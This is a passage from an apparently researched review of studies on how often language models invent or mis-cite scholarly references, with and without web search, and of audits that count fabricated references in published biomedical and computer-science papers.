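The cut-off cannot explain all of this, because GPT-4o-mini does badly in the first column even though a correct title was enough to avoid the "fabricated" label there. The bigger difference is the task. Naser asked for at least eight papers on a broad topic, such as liquid biopsy for early cancer detection, so a model could list the ones it recalled best. Filling a gap in a passage leaves much less choice. The real papers that models listed for Naser had median citation counts between about 360 and 1,130, roughly the range where Niimi found that GPT-4.1's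 recall became more reliable.

Of the five models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best result in the study by Topaz and colleagues and the worst in Naser's. It declined 14.9% of the requests in the first study, which explains some but not all of its lead. In Naser's study, it chose less famous papers than most of the other models, which may have made it less accurate. Naser also considers changes in training as a possible explanation, but his data cannot settle the question.

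### Topic and wording

Naser asked ten models for either the most important papers on a topic or significant advances from 2020 to 2025. All ten did worse on recent work. He reports fabrication rates of 74.1% for recent papers and 55.0% for older, influential ones, but his overall rate of about 42% should fall between those two figures. Some of his prompts only asked the models to choose papers from a list. If the overall rate includes those answers, they would lower it, and it would understate how often models invent references from memory. Because of this inconsistency, the finding that models do worse on recent work is more reliable than the size of the difference.

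The control prompt told the models not to cite any papers, and none of the 3,030 control answers contained a formal citation. He concludes from this that models invent references only when asked for them, but the result shows only that they followed the instruction. They might still invent references if the prompt didn't mention citations.

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared more and less familiar topics within one field. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on major depression, which is heavily researched; binge eating disorder, which is less so; and body dysmorphic disorder (a distressing preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance), which has the smallest literature of the three. For each disorder they requested one general overview and one specialised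 review of digital treatments, such as apps.

GPT-4o invented 35 of its 176 references (19.9%). The rate was 6% for depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. This may be because models recall papers better on topics that more people write about.

The effect of specialisation is less clear:

| Disorder | General review | Specialised review |
|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
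| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

Fabrication was more common with the narrower request for the first two disorders and less common for the third, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. Each cell in the table also represents only one review. References in the same review are not independent, because a model that starts inventing them may continue, so the statistical tests probably make the differences look more certain than they are. Several reviews per cell would have shown how much the rate varies by chance.

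Small tests in other specialties have the same weakness. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked three chatbots for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar emergencies. They turned search off and told the chatbots not to fabricate references. Grok-4 made no errors in its references on dangerously high pressure in the skull, but invented nine of its ten on brain monitoring.

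### Which errors count

Seifi and Seyfi's results also show that the measured rate of invented references depends heavily on which fields researchers check. Two specialists scored all 300 references without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

| Model | Any error | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 are almost equally bad by the first measure, while Grok-4 looks nearly twice as bad by the second, although with only ten answers per model that gap could be due to chance. Seifi and Seyfi use "hallucination" for any error, even a typing mistake in a page number, so a headline could cite either their 69% or their 27% for GPT-5.3 and be describing the same hundred references.

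Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) ran perhaps the test most directly relevant to treatment, in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*. They turned 70 recommendations from four American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons guidelines into questions, on subjects such as hip fractures and rotator cuff injuries. Five medical students each put all 70 questions to ChatGPT-5 in February and March 2026 and checked the references it gave.

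The 350 answers contained 2,736 references. Of these, 7.13% were fabricated and 49.34% were fully correct. The most common error was a wrong PMID, which appeared in 37.28% of references. Only 28 answers (8%) had a reference list with no mistakes.

ChatGPT could search the web at any point in this test, and Bernstein and colleagues neither controlled nor recorded when it did. The 7.13% rate therefore describes the product as people use it, with an unknown amount of searching. It does not show that ChatGPT-5 recalls references from memory better than the models in the other tests.

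The count also depends on how fabrication is defined. Bernstein and colleagues counted a study as fabricated if it was missing from PubMed, so their count could include some real publications. But 30.70% of the references had an error in the title, and ChatGPT-5 sometimes blended the titles of two similar studies into one. A strict test of titles might count some of those blends as fabrications.

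The rate per reference also understates how often users encounter invented references. About 7% of references were fabricated, but an answer typically had eight references. The spread that Bernstein and colleagues report implies that between a quarter and a half of the answers contained at least one invented reference.

### Models current in late 2026

The newest model in any of these tests is Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, and later models may be much better. In November 2026, the Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more"), by Губайловский, described a Stanford study of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The study repeated the prompts from 50 well-known findings about language models. Nearly half of the behaviours in those findings had practically disappeared, and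 the newest models hardly ever invented references.

That is encouraging, but it is a journalist's summary, not a rate we can compare with the biomedical ones. Repeating an old prompt also tests only whether a model still fails where earlier ones did, and a model that passes could still invent references on a more obscure subject.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 recent models on questions from Thai court decisions, and its public leaderboard reports hallucinated citations alongside the scores. Without a search tool, only five of the open-weight models (those that anyone can download) recalled any Thai law.

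A model that rarely invents statutes may still invent papers, though. A citation to a statute is mostly the name of a law and a section number. Sections are numbered in sequence, so a model that knows the law's name and guesses a number in the right range will usually cite a real section, even if it is the wrong one. A guessed article title will almost never match a real paper.

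## Does searching the web or a database solve the problem?

A model with search can look for a paper, read its record and cite it instead of guessing a title. In a recent test on cardiology reviews, invented papers almost disappeared when the models could search. But between 11% and 30% of the references were still wrong, mostly because the identifier belonged to a different article.

### From the question to the reference

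Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot with search whether hormone treatment can protect a boy's fertility during chemotherapy. The system typically goes through six steps, and each can go wrong in a different way.

The model first writes a search query. If the query leaves out that the patient is a boy, most of the results may be about adult women. The search engine or database can return only what it has indexed, so a very new paper may be missing. It may also rank a news story above the trial the story describes. The system then opens a few of the results, which may include a paper on a related question or a web page whose own bibliography contains an invented reference.

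At the reading step, the model often gets only part of the source. Developers who give a model its own library usually cut the texts into short chunks and turn each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Software then fetches the chunks whose numbers are closest to those of the question. According to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, this is the most common form of retrieval-augmented generation, and the answers can still contain hallucinations. For example, one chunk might report that a drug preserved sperm production, while the fact that the subjects were rats is in a chunk the software did not fetch.

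After the search, the model writes the claim. It may overstate the result, or write a sentence from memory and attach the nearest search result to it. In either case, the cited source doesn't support the claim. The model then writes the reference token by token, just as it would without search, unless other software copies the record. If the page it read shows a title and authors but no PMID, the model may supply a number anyway, which misattributes the reference even though the search succeeded.

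### Cardiology reviews written with search on

According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), a summary of an August 2026 preprint, Shin, Lee and colleagues had three models write 270 narrative reviews on cardiology with web search on, then compared all 8,050 references with PubMed. With about 30 references per review, even the best model made three or four errors in a typical bibliography.

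| Model | Problematic references | Expected number in a list of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.2% | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.6% | 8.9 |

Misattributed references, each with another article's PMID, made up 77% of the errors, and fabricated references made up only 0.6%. If the three models wrote similar numbers of references, about 1,900 references had errors, including roughly 1,450 misattributions and 11 fabrications.

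The 77% must be a share of the errors, because fewer than a third of any model's references had problems. Yesil Science also gives the 0.6% as a share of the errors, which would mean 11 fabrications, but it could also be a share of all 8,050 references, which would mean about 48. Either way, the models invented fewer than one reference in 100.

Without search, GPT-5.5 invented 14.5% of its references in the 26-model test by Topaz and colleagues, and Claude Opus 4.8 invented 21.3% of those it gave. These rates are only roughly comparable with those from Shin and colleagues, who let the models choose what to cite. The 26-model test asked for one missing reference at a time, often for a passage that no real paper may fit. Shin and colleagues also ran every review with search on, so we can't tell from their results exactly how much of the difference comes from searching, but the drop is so large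 that search probably explains much of it.

Yesil Science describes the remaining problem as real papers cited for claims that do not appear in them. The 77% measures something slightly different, because a model may have found the right paper and described it accurately but given the wrong number for it. That number would lead the reader to an unrelated article, but correcting it would fix the reference.

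The summary also concludes that popular topics are just as prone to errors as obscure ones, because the difference between topics with more and fewer publications was not statistically significant (P = 0.052). This is a weak basis for saying there is no difference, since the result only just missed the usual cut-off of 0.05.

### The right paper with the wrong details

The models in the cardiology test had to find suitable papers as well as cite them. Rao and Callison-Burch tested only the citing. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for each reference in BibTeX, a format that many scientists use to store bibliographies. All three models could search the web, and they did so for 97.4% of the entries.

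Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field, but this sounds worse than it is because an entry with no issue number counts as faulty. Of the individual fields, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were made up and 1.0% came from another source. Each test was a single request, although the study's title refers to "publishing agents". An agent writing a whole manuscript might catch some of these errors, or add more.

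How well known the paper was made a larger difference than which model wrote the entry:

| Papers | All fields correct or not, combined | Year | DOI | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 98.7% | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 88.3% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| New, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 41.4% |

The second column is the share of individual fields that were correct. If the models had copied what they found, a paper's fame should have mattered much less. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still relied heavily on memory, often finding the right paper but then reconstructing its details instead of copying them. The researchers could not observe this directly, because the companies' search tools do not show whether a model copied a field from a page.

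Memory can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 could not have memorised any of the new papers, because its training data ended in October 2024, before they came out. Yet it got 59.7% of the fields right for AI papers from 2025 and only 34.6% for those from 2026. More likely, search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers properly. Rao and Callison-Burch also interpret the drop this way.

Consulting more pages did not make up for this. GPT-5 used a median of 50 sources per entry and got 81.4% of the fields right, while Gemini 3 Flash used a median of eight and got 88.9% right.

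Medicine had the lowest accuracy of the four disciplines, with 77.7% of fields correct, compared with 86.8% in both materials science and quantum computing. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this mainly to missing or incomplete volume, issue and page numbers, which biomedical databases record inconsistently.

The models described the wrong paper in only 14 of the 1,372 faulty entries. Most errors in the cardiology study did involve a different article, but the two tests differed. The models in the BibTeX test already had the title and weren't asked for a PMID. In the cardiology test, one wrong number made a reference count as misattributed, even if every other field was right.

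### Why a wrong PMID still works

If a model fills in a PMID from memory, the number will almost certainly match some PubMed record. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to answer 40 medical questions with citations in seven formats. Five were standard styles, such as Vancouver and APA, which give authors, title and journal. The other two were a bare DOI and a bare PMID. They describe no search tool for either model, so the test measured what the models could supply unaided.

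The researchers matched each citation to an article in PubMed where they could. They then used Med-V1, a small language model they had trained for the purpose, to assess from the title and abstract whether the article supported the claim.

| Format requested | Citations matched to an article | Matched but unsupported, GPT-4o | Matched but unsupported, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five standard styles | 44.6–83.3% | 42.8–55.8% | 44.9–53.0% |
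| DOI | Fewer than half | Over 80% | 47.5% |
| PMID | 100% | 96.3% | 85.7% |

Every PMID belonged to a real article, but hardly any of the articles GPT-4o cited supported its claims. In one case, GPT-5 cited an article on imaging in keyhole surgery for its claim about emollients (skin moisturisers).

The numbering system explains most of this. The NLM assigns PMIDs in sequence, so nearly any number in the range already used belongs to some article. DOIs have longer, less predictable suffixes, so a guessed one usually doesn't work. A working DOI is therefore at least weak evidence that the model has learned something about the paper, while a working PMID is almost none. Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 had memorised DOIs better than GPT-4o, which would explain why GPT-5's working DOIs were about as reliable as its ordinary references.

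The differences among the standard styles are harder to interpret. Citations in the NLM, AMA and Vancouver styles, which are common in medicine, matched a PubMed article 61.4% to 83.3% of the time, compared with 44.6% to 50.4% for APA and MLA. Jin and colleagues count every failed match as a fabrication, but a real book or web page would also fail because it isn't in PubMed. The matching software may also handle medical styles better. The gap in match rates may therefore overstate how much asking for Vancouver instead of APA prevents invented references.

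The study shows that guessing PMIDs would produce errors much like the cardiology errors, but it doesn't show that a model with search also guesses them. Wrong PMIDs were also the most common fault when Bernstein and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, which could search at will.

A dead link gives the reader a reason to look further. Software that checks only whether an identifier resolves would have passed every PMID in the test by Jin and colleagues. A person who clicks the link will notice if a paper on keyhole surgery is cited for a claim about moisturisers, but may not notice if the link leads to a different cardiology trial of the same drug. Yesil Science suggests that busy peer reviewers may check that a link works without comparing the article. This is a plausible guess, but the study did not test reviewers' behaviour.

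### Whether the source supports the claim

A citation can have correct details and still not support the claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for what the user intends to do. A list of links usually shows only that the sources exist. The user has to check the rest after the chatbot has already given a convenient answer, and may lack the time, database access or medical knowledge to do so.

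SourceCheckup, which Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in April 2025, is the best-known test of whether the sources a model cites support the individual medical statements in its answers. Everything PR News' *The Citation Accuracy Crisis* reports that between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported, depending on the model. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but its sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

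Together, these two results for GPT-4o suggest that its unsupported statements were concentrated in some of its answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7^5), but about half of the answers were. Unless most answers contained only one or two statements, GPT-4o must have cited well on some questions and badly on others. A doctor therefore can't use the average to judge how far to trust a particular answer.

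GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so the 30% figure may be too high for current models. It also doesn't measure how often medical advice is false, since a model can cite the wrong source for a true statement.

A fair comparison also needs a human baseline. Baethge and Jergas estimated that 16.9% of quotations in medical articles are wrong, but their reviewers followed different rules and usually had more than an abstract. Jin and colleagues provide a closer comparison because they also ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 citations from 6,152 clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025. Med-V1 classified the source as supporting the guideline's statement in only 54.2% of cases. By the same measure, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored about 44% to 57% when they cited in a standard style and the citation matched an article.

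Med-V1 reads only the title and abstract, and authors often cite a detail that appears only in the full text, so its results do not show that nearly half of all guideline citations are bad. For most of the guideline citations without support, the abstract was inconclusive. The figure of roughly 50% for the two chatbots therefore probably overstates their errors as well, perhaps by a lot. The difference between standard styles and PMIDs is much more reliable, because reading only abstracts is very unlikely to produce such a wide gap.

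Contradictions are a better sign of serious errors in the guidelines. Med-V1 flagged about 5% of the citations because the abstract seemed to contradict the statement. Two annotators reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32, including 17 about whether a treatment works. One guideline stated that exercise before a knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery, citing a pilot trial that had found no lasting benefit. Jin and colleagues do not attribute such errors to AI, and many of the guidelines are older than ChatGPT.

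### Copying the record and checking it afterwards

The simplest way to keep a model from corrupting references is to have software copy them from a database. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a 2026 test by Szeider in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify 104 computer science papers from deliberately vague descriptions. With web search alone, it produced a perfect reference for 28.2% of them. When software exported the record directly from DBLP, a computer science database, 82.7% were perfect. Rao and Callison-Burch also cite a 2024 comparison by Aljamaan and colleagues, in which the retrieval-based research tools Elicit and SciSpace made almost none of the reference errors common in ordinary chatbots. Neither result shows whether a paper supports the claim it is cited for.

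Rao and Callison-Burch built clibib, a tool that fetches the publisher's record for a paper without using a language model. They tried it in two ways. In the first, GPT-5 and Claude could call the tool while they searched and wrote the entry. The share of correct fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but the models also introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct.

In the second, each model finished its entry first. Software then looked up the official record, and the model compared the two field by field. Across all three models, the share of correct fields rose from 83.6% to 91.5% and the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%, while only 0.8% of the correct fields became incorrect. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models do better when searching and revising are separate tasks.

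Part of the second version's advantage may come from how it got the paper's DOI or web address. According to the published procedure, the software took it from the test's own data, while in the first version the model had to find it before using the tool. A doctor who has only a title would also have to find the right record first, so the gain in ordinary use could be smaller.

Shin and colleagues also checked references after the models had written them. They used Chain-of-Verification, in which a language model breaks the checking of a text into separate questions and answers them one at a time. On 270 references that experts had already judged, it caught 60 of the 62 problematic ones (a sensitivity of 96.8%) and wrongly flagged about three of the 208 sound ones (a specificity of 98.6%). If it checked 30-reference reviews by GPT-5.5, it would on average find nearly all of the three or four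 errors in each and wrongly flag a sound reference in fewer than half of the reviews.

The checker was also a language model, so this result is evidence that a model can find such errors when checking is its only task. It is weaker evidence for Yesil Science's conclusion that models with search can't be trusted to correct their own sources. The sample had only 62 problematic references, so the checker's true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 89%, and it might be even lower outside cardiology.

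The method also caught every fabricated reference in the set, but there can't have been many. About 23% of the 270 references were problematic, almost the same share as in the whole study, so the set was probably fairly typical. At the study's fabrication rates, 270 references would include one or two fabricated ones at most.

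## How many fabricated references are in the published literature?

Two large audits from 2026 found very different rates. In their *Lancet* audit, Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million in biomedical papers from one archive, or about one in 24,000. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues put the rate in the same archive at about one in 370 by August 2025. The teams counted different things over different periods, and the higher rate is probably more accurate for recent papers.

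### Checking references one at a time

Topaz started the audit after a mistake of his own, 林 (2026) reports in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* ("Is AI causing a crisis in biomedical research?"). He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked all the references, but the journal's editor queried one that the chatbot had made up and added.

His team took 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, the NLM's free archive of full-text articles. The papers appeared between 1 January 2023 and 18 February 2026, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Together they contain about 125.6 million references.

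According to CIDRAP, software took each reference that had an identifier, fetched the record the identifier led to, and compared the two. When they disagreed, a series of filters removed harmless differences, such as a shortened title. The software then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Google Scholar, Crossref (an agency that registers DOIs) and OpenAlex (an open catalogue of research). Only titles missing from all four counted as fabricated.

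This method can't check a reference that has no identifier. Accounts of the audit differ on which identifiers counted. Practical Neurology lists as a limitation that the audit excluded references without PubMed identifiers, while Badalova and Mayr (2026) write in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that a DOI was enough. Either way, the team left out about 28.5 million references, or 23% of the total.

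At the system's estimated precision of 91%, about 3,700 of the 4,046 references it labelled fabricated really were, and about 360 were false alarms. If the false alarms are spread evenly over the papers, they add about 1.5 references per 10,000 papers. That would be a large part of the 2023 rate of about 4 but a small part of the 2026 rate of 56.9, so the true increase may be steeper than the published one.

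The team did not estimate the system's recall, the share of all fabricated references that it catches, so the audit gives a reasonable minimum but no estimate of the total.

Two outside researchers criticised the audit in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), which misprints the total as 4,406. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, called the findings serious but said that the letter left out a lot of detail about its methods. The team had validated the system on 500 records, and she wanted to know more about how they designed it, how they corrected its errors and whether others could reproduce the results. The missing detail matters most for the exact numbers. Errors in the filter could easily shift the total, but the filter would have to become much less strict over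 time to produce a twelvefold rise.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it counts every fabricated reference equally. Some are *critical references*, which a paper's conclusion depends on, while others support a passing remark in the introduction. He also sees a bigger problem in AI-generated references that are real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Both objections limit how well the count measures damage to the literature, but neither makes the count wrong.

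### Papers affected and references per paper

News reports quote two easily confused measures from the audit. One is the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference. The other is the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which is higher because some papers have several.

| Period | Papers with at least one | The same, per 10,000 papers | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
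|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

The share of affected papers rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026, while the number of fabricated references rose more than twelvefold because the average per affected paper also grew, from just over one to about 1.6. Still, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers (91%) have only one or two.

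The same confusion affects the finding that review articles have a 57% higher rate than other papers, at 16.7 versus 10.6 per 10,000. 林 presents these as numbers of fabricated references. But the whole audit found 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, so reviews would have to make up about 95% of the archive to produce that average. The figures fit much better as numbers of papers with at least one fabricated reference, for which the overall rate was 11.4 per 10,000. Reviews would then make up about 13% of the archive, which is plausible.

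A review is therefore about 57% more likely than another paper to contain a fabricated reference, but each of its references may be no more likely to be fabricated. Topaz mentions that reviews have longer bibliographies, and so more chances to include an invented entry. If reviews cite 57% more works than other papers, length alone could account for most of the difference. He also suggests that authors rely on AI more when they have a large literature to summarise, but testing this would require the rate of fabrication per reference.

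### Measuring the rise above an older baseline

Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references whose titles could not be found, and how much that share had grown since language models became common. They did not try to decide whether any particular reference was fabricated.

They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Three hold preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. The preprint archives are arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). From the fourth archive, PubMed Central, they took a random 10% of papers published since 2020.

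Their software first looked for each title in two large catalogues and found 95.1% of them. Many of the rest were web pages, news stories or titles the software had misread. A language model removed the entries that didn't look academic and cleaned up the other titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. A final search in Google Scholar found some of the remaining titles.

Some of the remaining references pointed to invented works, but others pointed to real publications that no catalogue had indexed. Separating the two by hand takes a lot of work. In *Testing Our Foundations*, a title search found no match for 239 of 904 references to computing education venues, and the researchers then had to look into each one.

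Zhao and colleagues avoided this work by using the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. Suppose 0.5% of references had no match in 2021 and 0.8% had none in 2025. If ordinary errors are as common as before, they account for 0.5%, and the other 0.3% is the excess. They used a regression to estimate this excess for each month. They call it "hallucinated citations", although they can't tell which of the unmatched references belong to it.

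| Archive | Excess share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the hallucinated references because it is so much larger. PubMed Central's monthly number is scaled up from the 10% sample. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in the four archives in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. Because the estimate is partly a projection, its last few digits mean little.

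The method depends on ordinary errors staying about as common as they were before 2023. One reason to doubt this is that catalogues take time to index new work. By 2026 they had had years to add papers cited in 2020, but only months to add some of those cited in 2025. This delay could raise the unmatched share even if language models fabricated no references. The Google Scholar search should have caught many such papers, and Zhao and colleagues report that their sensitivity tests gave very similar results. They consider their estimate a lower bound because they accepted titles with spelling and formatting errors and did not look at other kinds of mistake.

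### Why the rates differ by a factor of 65

The *Lancet* audit's rate of one in 24,000 is about 0.004%. Zhao and colleagues reported a rate of 0.27% for PubMed Central, about 65 times as high.

Part of the difference comes from the dates. The total from Topaz and colleagues' *Lancet* audit covers just over three years, including 2023, when fabricated references were rare. Zhao and colleagues' rate is for a single month near the end of a steep rise. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, and the average paper had about 39 references that the team could check. That is 0.013% of references, about three times the average for the whole period. Zhao and colleagues' rate is still about 20 times higher.

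The requirement for an identifier could explain nearly all of that. In many cases a publisher's software adds identifiers after the author submits the paper, by searching for each title in a database. The software should find nothing for an invented title, so the reference will often have no identifier, and the *Lancet* team would never have checked it. The fabricated references the team found must have had identifiers for other articles. A language model may have made up the number, or the publisher's software may have matched the invented title to a similar real one. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article suspects that such false matches are common.

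This explanation is plausible given the numbers. The average paper in the *Lancet* audit had about 51 references, of which about 12 went unchecked because they had no usable identifier. That is about 120,000 unchecked references per 10,000 papers. At the rate that Zhao and colleagues found, 10,000 papers would contain about 1,400 hallucinated references. Even if almost all of these were unchecked, they would make up only a little over 1% of the unchecked references.

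The two teams also defined fabricated references differently. Each filter in the *Lancet* audit reduces false alarms but may also remove fabrications. Zhao and colleagues counted any increase in titles they couldn't find, which could include a few real works with badly garbled titles.

0.27% is therefore the better estimate of how common fabricated references are in recent biomedical papers, though it is rough. The *Lancet* audit is more useful for finding papers to correct, because each of its 4,046 cases is a specific reference that someone can look up. Both sources show a steep rise from mid-2024.

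### Computer science conferences

Several teams have audited papers in the annual proceedings of computer science conferences. These audits are much smaller, but the researchers could check many doubtful references by hand and did not need an identifier.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. The researchers used software to find references whose titles were missing from the databases they searched, mostly among references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences. They then checked the 2,950 papers with at least one such reference and found hallucinated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. They treat these numbers as a minimum because they did not check most other kinds of reference.

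In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. They found no references with non-existent titles in 2021 and 38 in 2025. Some of the 38 were rephrased versions of real titles and might have passed a more lenient test.

Two groups examined papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and got very different results. *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* (The Decoder) reports that the AI-detection company GPTZero confirmed at least 100 hallucinated references in 51 papers. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) estimates that roughly one paper in 20 had at least two. One reason for the difference is that *Phantom References* also counted real works with substantially wrong author lists, and the tests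 of chatbots showed that models get authors wrong far more often than they invent titles.

*GhostCite* (2026) covers papers from leading AI and security conferences over a longer period, from 2020 to 2025. According to a summary by Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, 1.07% of 56,381 papers had an invalid or fabricated reference, and the rate rose by 80.9% in 2025.

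| Audit | Conferences | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology, 2024 | 0.28% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology, 2025 | 2.59% |
| Bienz and colleagues | High-performance computing, 2021 | None |
| Bienz and colleagues | High-performance computing, 2025 | 3.7% (13 of 353) |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS, 2025 | 1.1% (51 of 4,841) |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | About 5%, with two or more each |
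| *GhostCite* | AI and security, 2020–2025 | 1.07% |

All the 2025 rates are well above the 0.2% that Topaz and colleagues found for biomedical papers that year. Computer scientists probably use language models more than doctors do, but that may not be enough to explain the difference. When Zhao and colleagues applied one method to arXiv and PubMed Central, the rate for arXiv was only about 1.4 times as high. This comparison is imperfect because computer science has a higher rate than arXiv as a whole, but it is further evidence that the *Lancet* audit missed many fabrications.

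Automated audits can also miss fabricated references when the software fails to extract a paper's reference list. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* reports 13 fabricated references in four of 50 AI survey papers. The first version of that audit extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers, including three of the four with fabricated references.

### Who cites invented work, and who gets the credit

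Zhao and colleagues also compared authors whose papers contained hallucinated references with authors who wrote similar papers in the same field and at the same date. Since they didn't know which unmatched references were hallucinated, they used each one's date to estimate the probability that it was. An unmatched reference from 2021 is almost certainly an ordinary error. One from 2025 would have a three in eight chance of being hallucinated in the example above, where the unmatched share rose from 0.5% to 0.8%.

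Researchers who cited non-existent work tended to be less experienced. In PubMed Central, the last author, who is usually the senior researcher, had published 27.4% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors in the comparison group. On the three preprint servers, the gap was between 62% and 73%. Authors working alone or in small teams also had higher rates of non-existent references. A newcomer is less likely to notice an unfamiliar title, and a small team has fewer people to check. By 2025, the researchers who cited non-existent work had increased their output to about the level of the comparison group.

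The names in the hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match a researcher with a publication record, so models invented some authors as well as titles. The researchers whose names did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references, and slightly more of them had male names. This fits with Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 recalls the details of famous papers more reliably than those of obscure ones. When a model has to fill in an author, it is more likely to produce a well-known name.

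The real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. Zhao and colleagues suspect that many of these also came from language models. If so, the models affect who gets cited far more through real references than through invented ones, because the real ones are much more numerous. The evidence is only suggestive, because inexperienced authors might cite famous researchers more often without a model's help.

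### What moderators and journals let through

Volunteer moderators and screening software check papers submitted to arXiv, but they do not systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 rejected submissions. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected papers were hallucinated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Papers with poor references evidently tend to have other faults that moderators notice. But because arXiv accepts most submissions, an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references were in papers it accepted.

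Peer review removed even fewer hallucinated references. The team checked the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. This figure covers only preprints that reached a journal, so it doesn't measure how many papers reviewers rejected because of their references.

Higher-impact journals do not consistently have fewer hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues divided the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by scientific impact. The top group had a markedly lower rate of hallucinated references and the bottom group a markedly higher one, but among the groups in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

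Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fabrications in his audit were concentrated among large open-access journals and publishers. One publisher's rate was more than 14 times that of the most selective journals. He declined to name it, saying that comparisons would be misleading without adjusting for the number and type of papers each publisher contributes. Because the impact groups mix journals from many publishers, a few publishers could have very high rates even if impact makes little difference across most journals.

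### Language models, paper mills or changes in indexing?

Neither audit can prove where any one reference came from. Topaz and colleagues name three possible reasons for the rise: wider use of language models, more activity by paper mills, and changes in which journals PubMed Central includes.

Their main evidence that language models caused the increase is its timing. The rate stayed flat throughout 2023 and began to climb in mid-2024. They explain the delay by noting that biomedical papers take about 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. That explains only part of the delay, since an author who used ChatGPT in early 2023 could have had a paper in print by that autumn. On preprint servers, where papers appear much sooner, the steepest rise also began around mid-2024.

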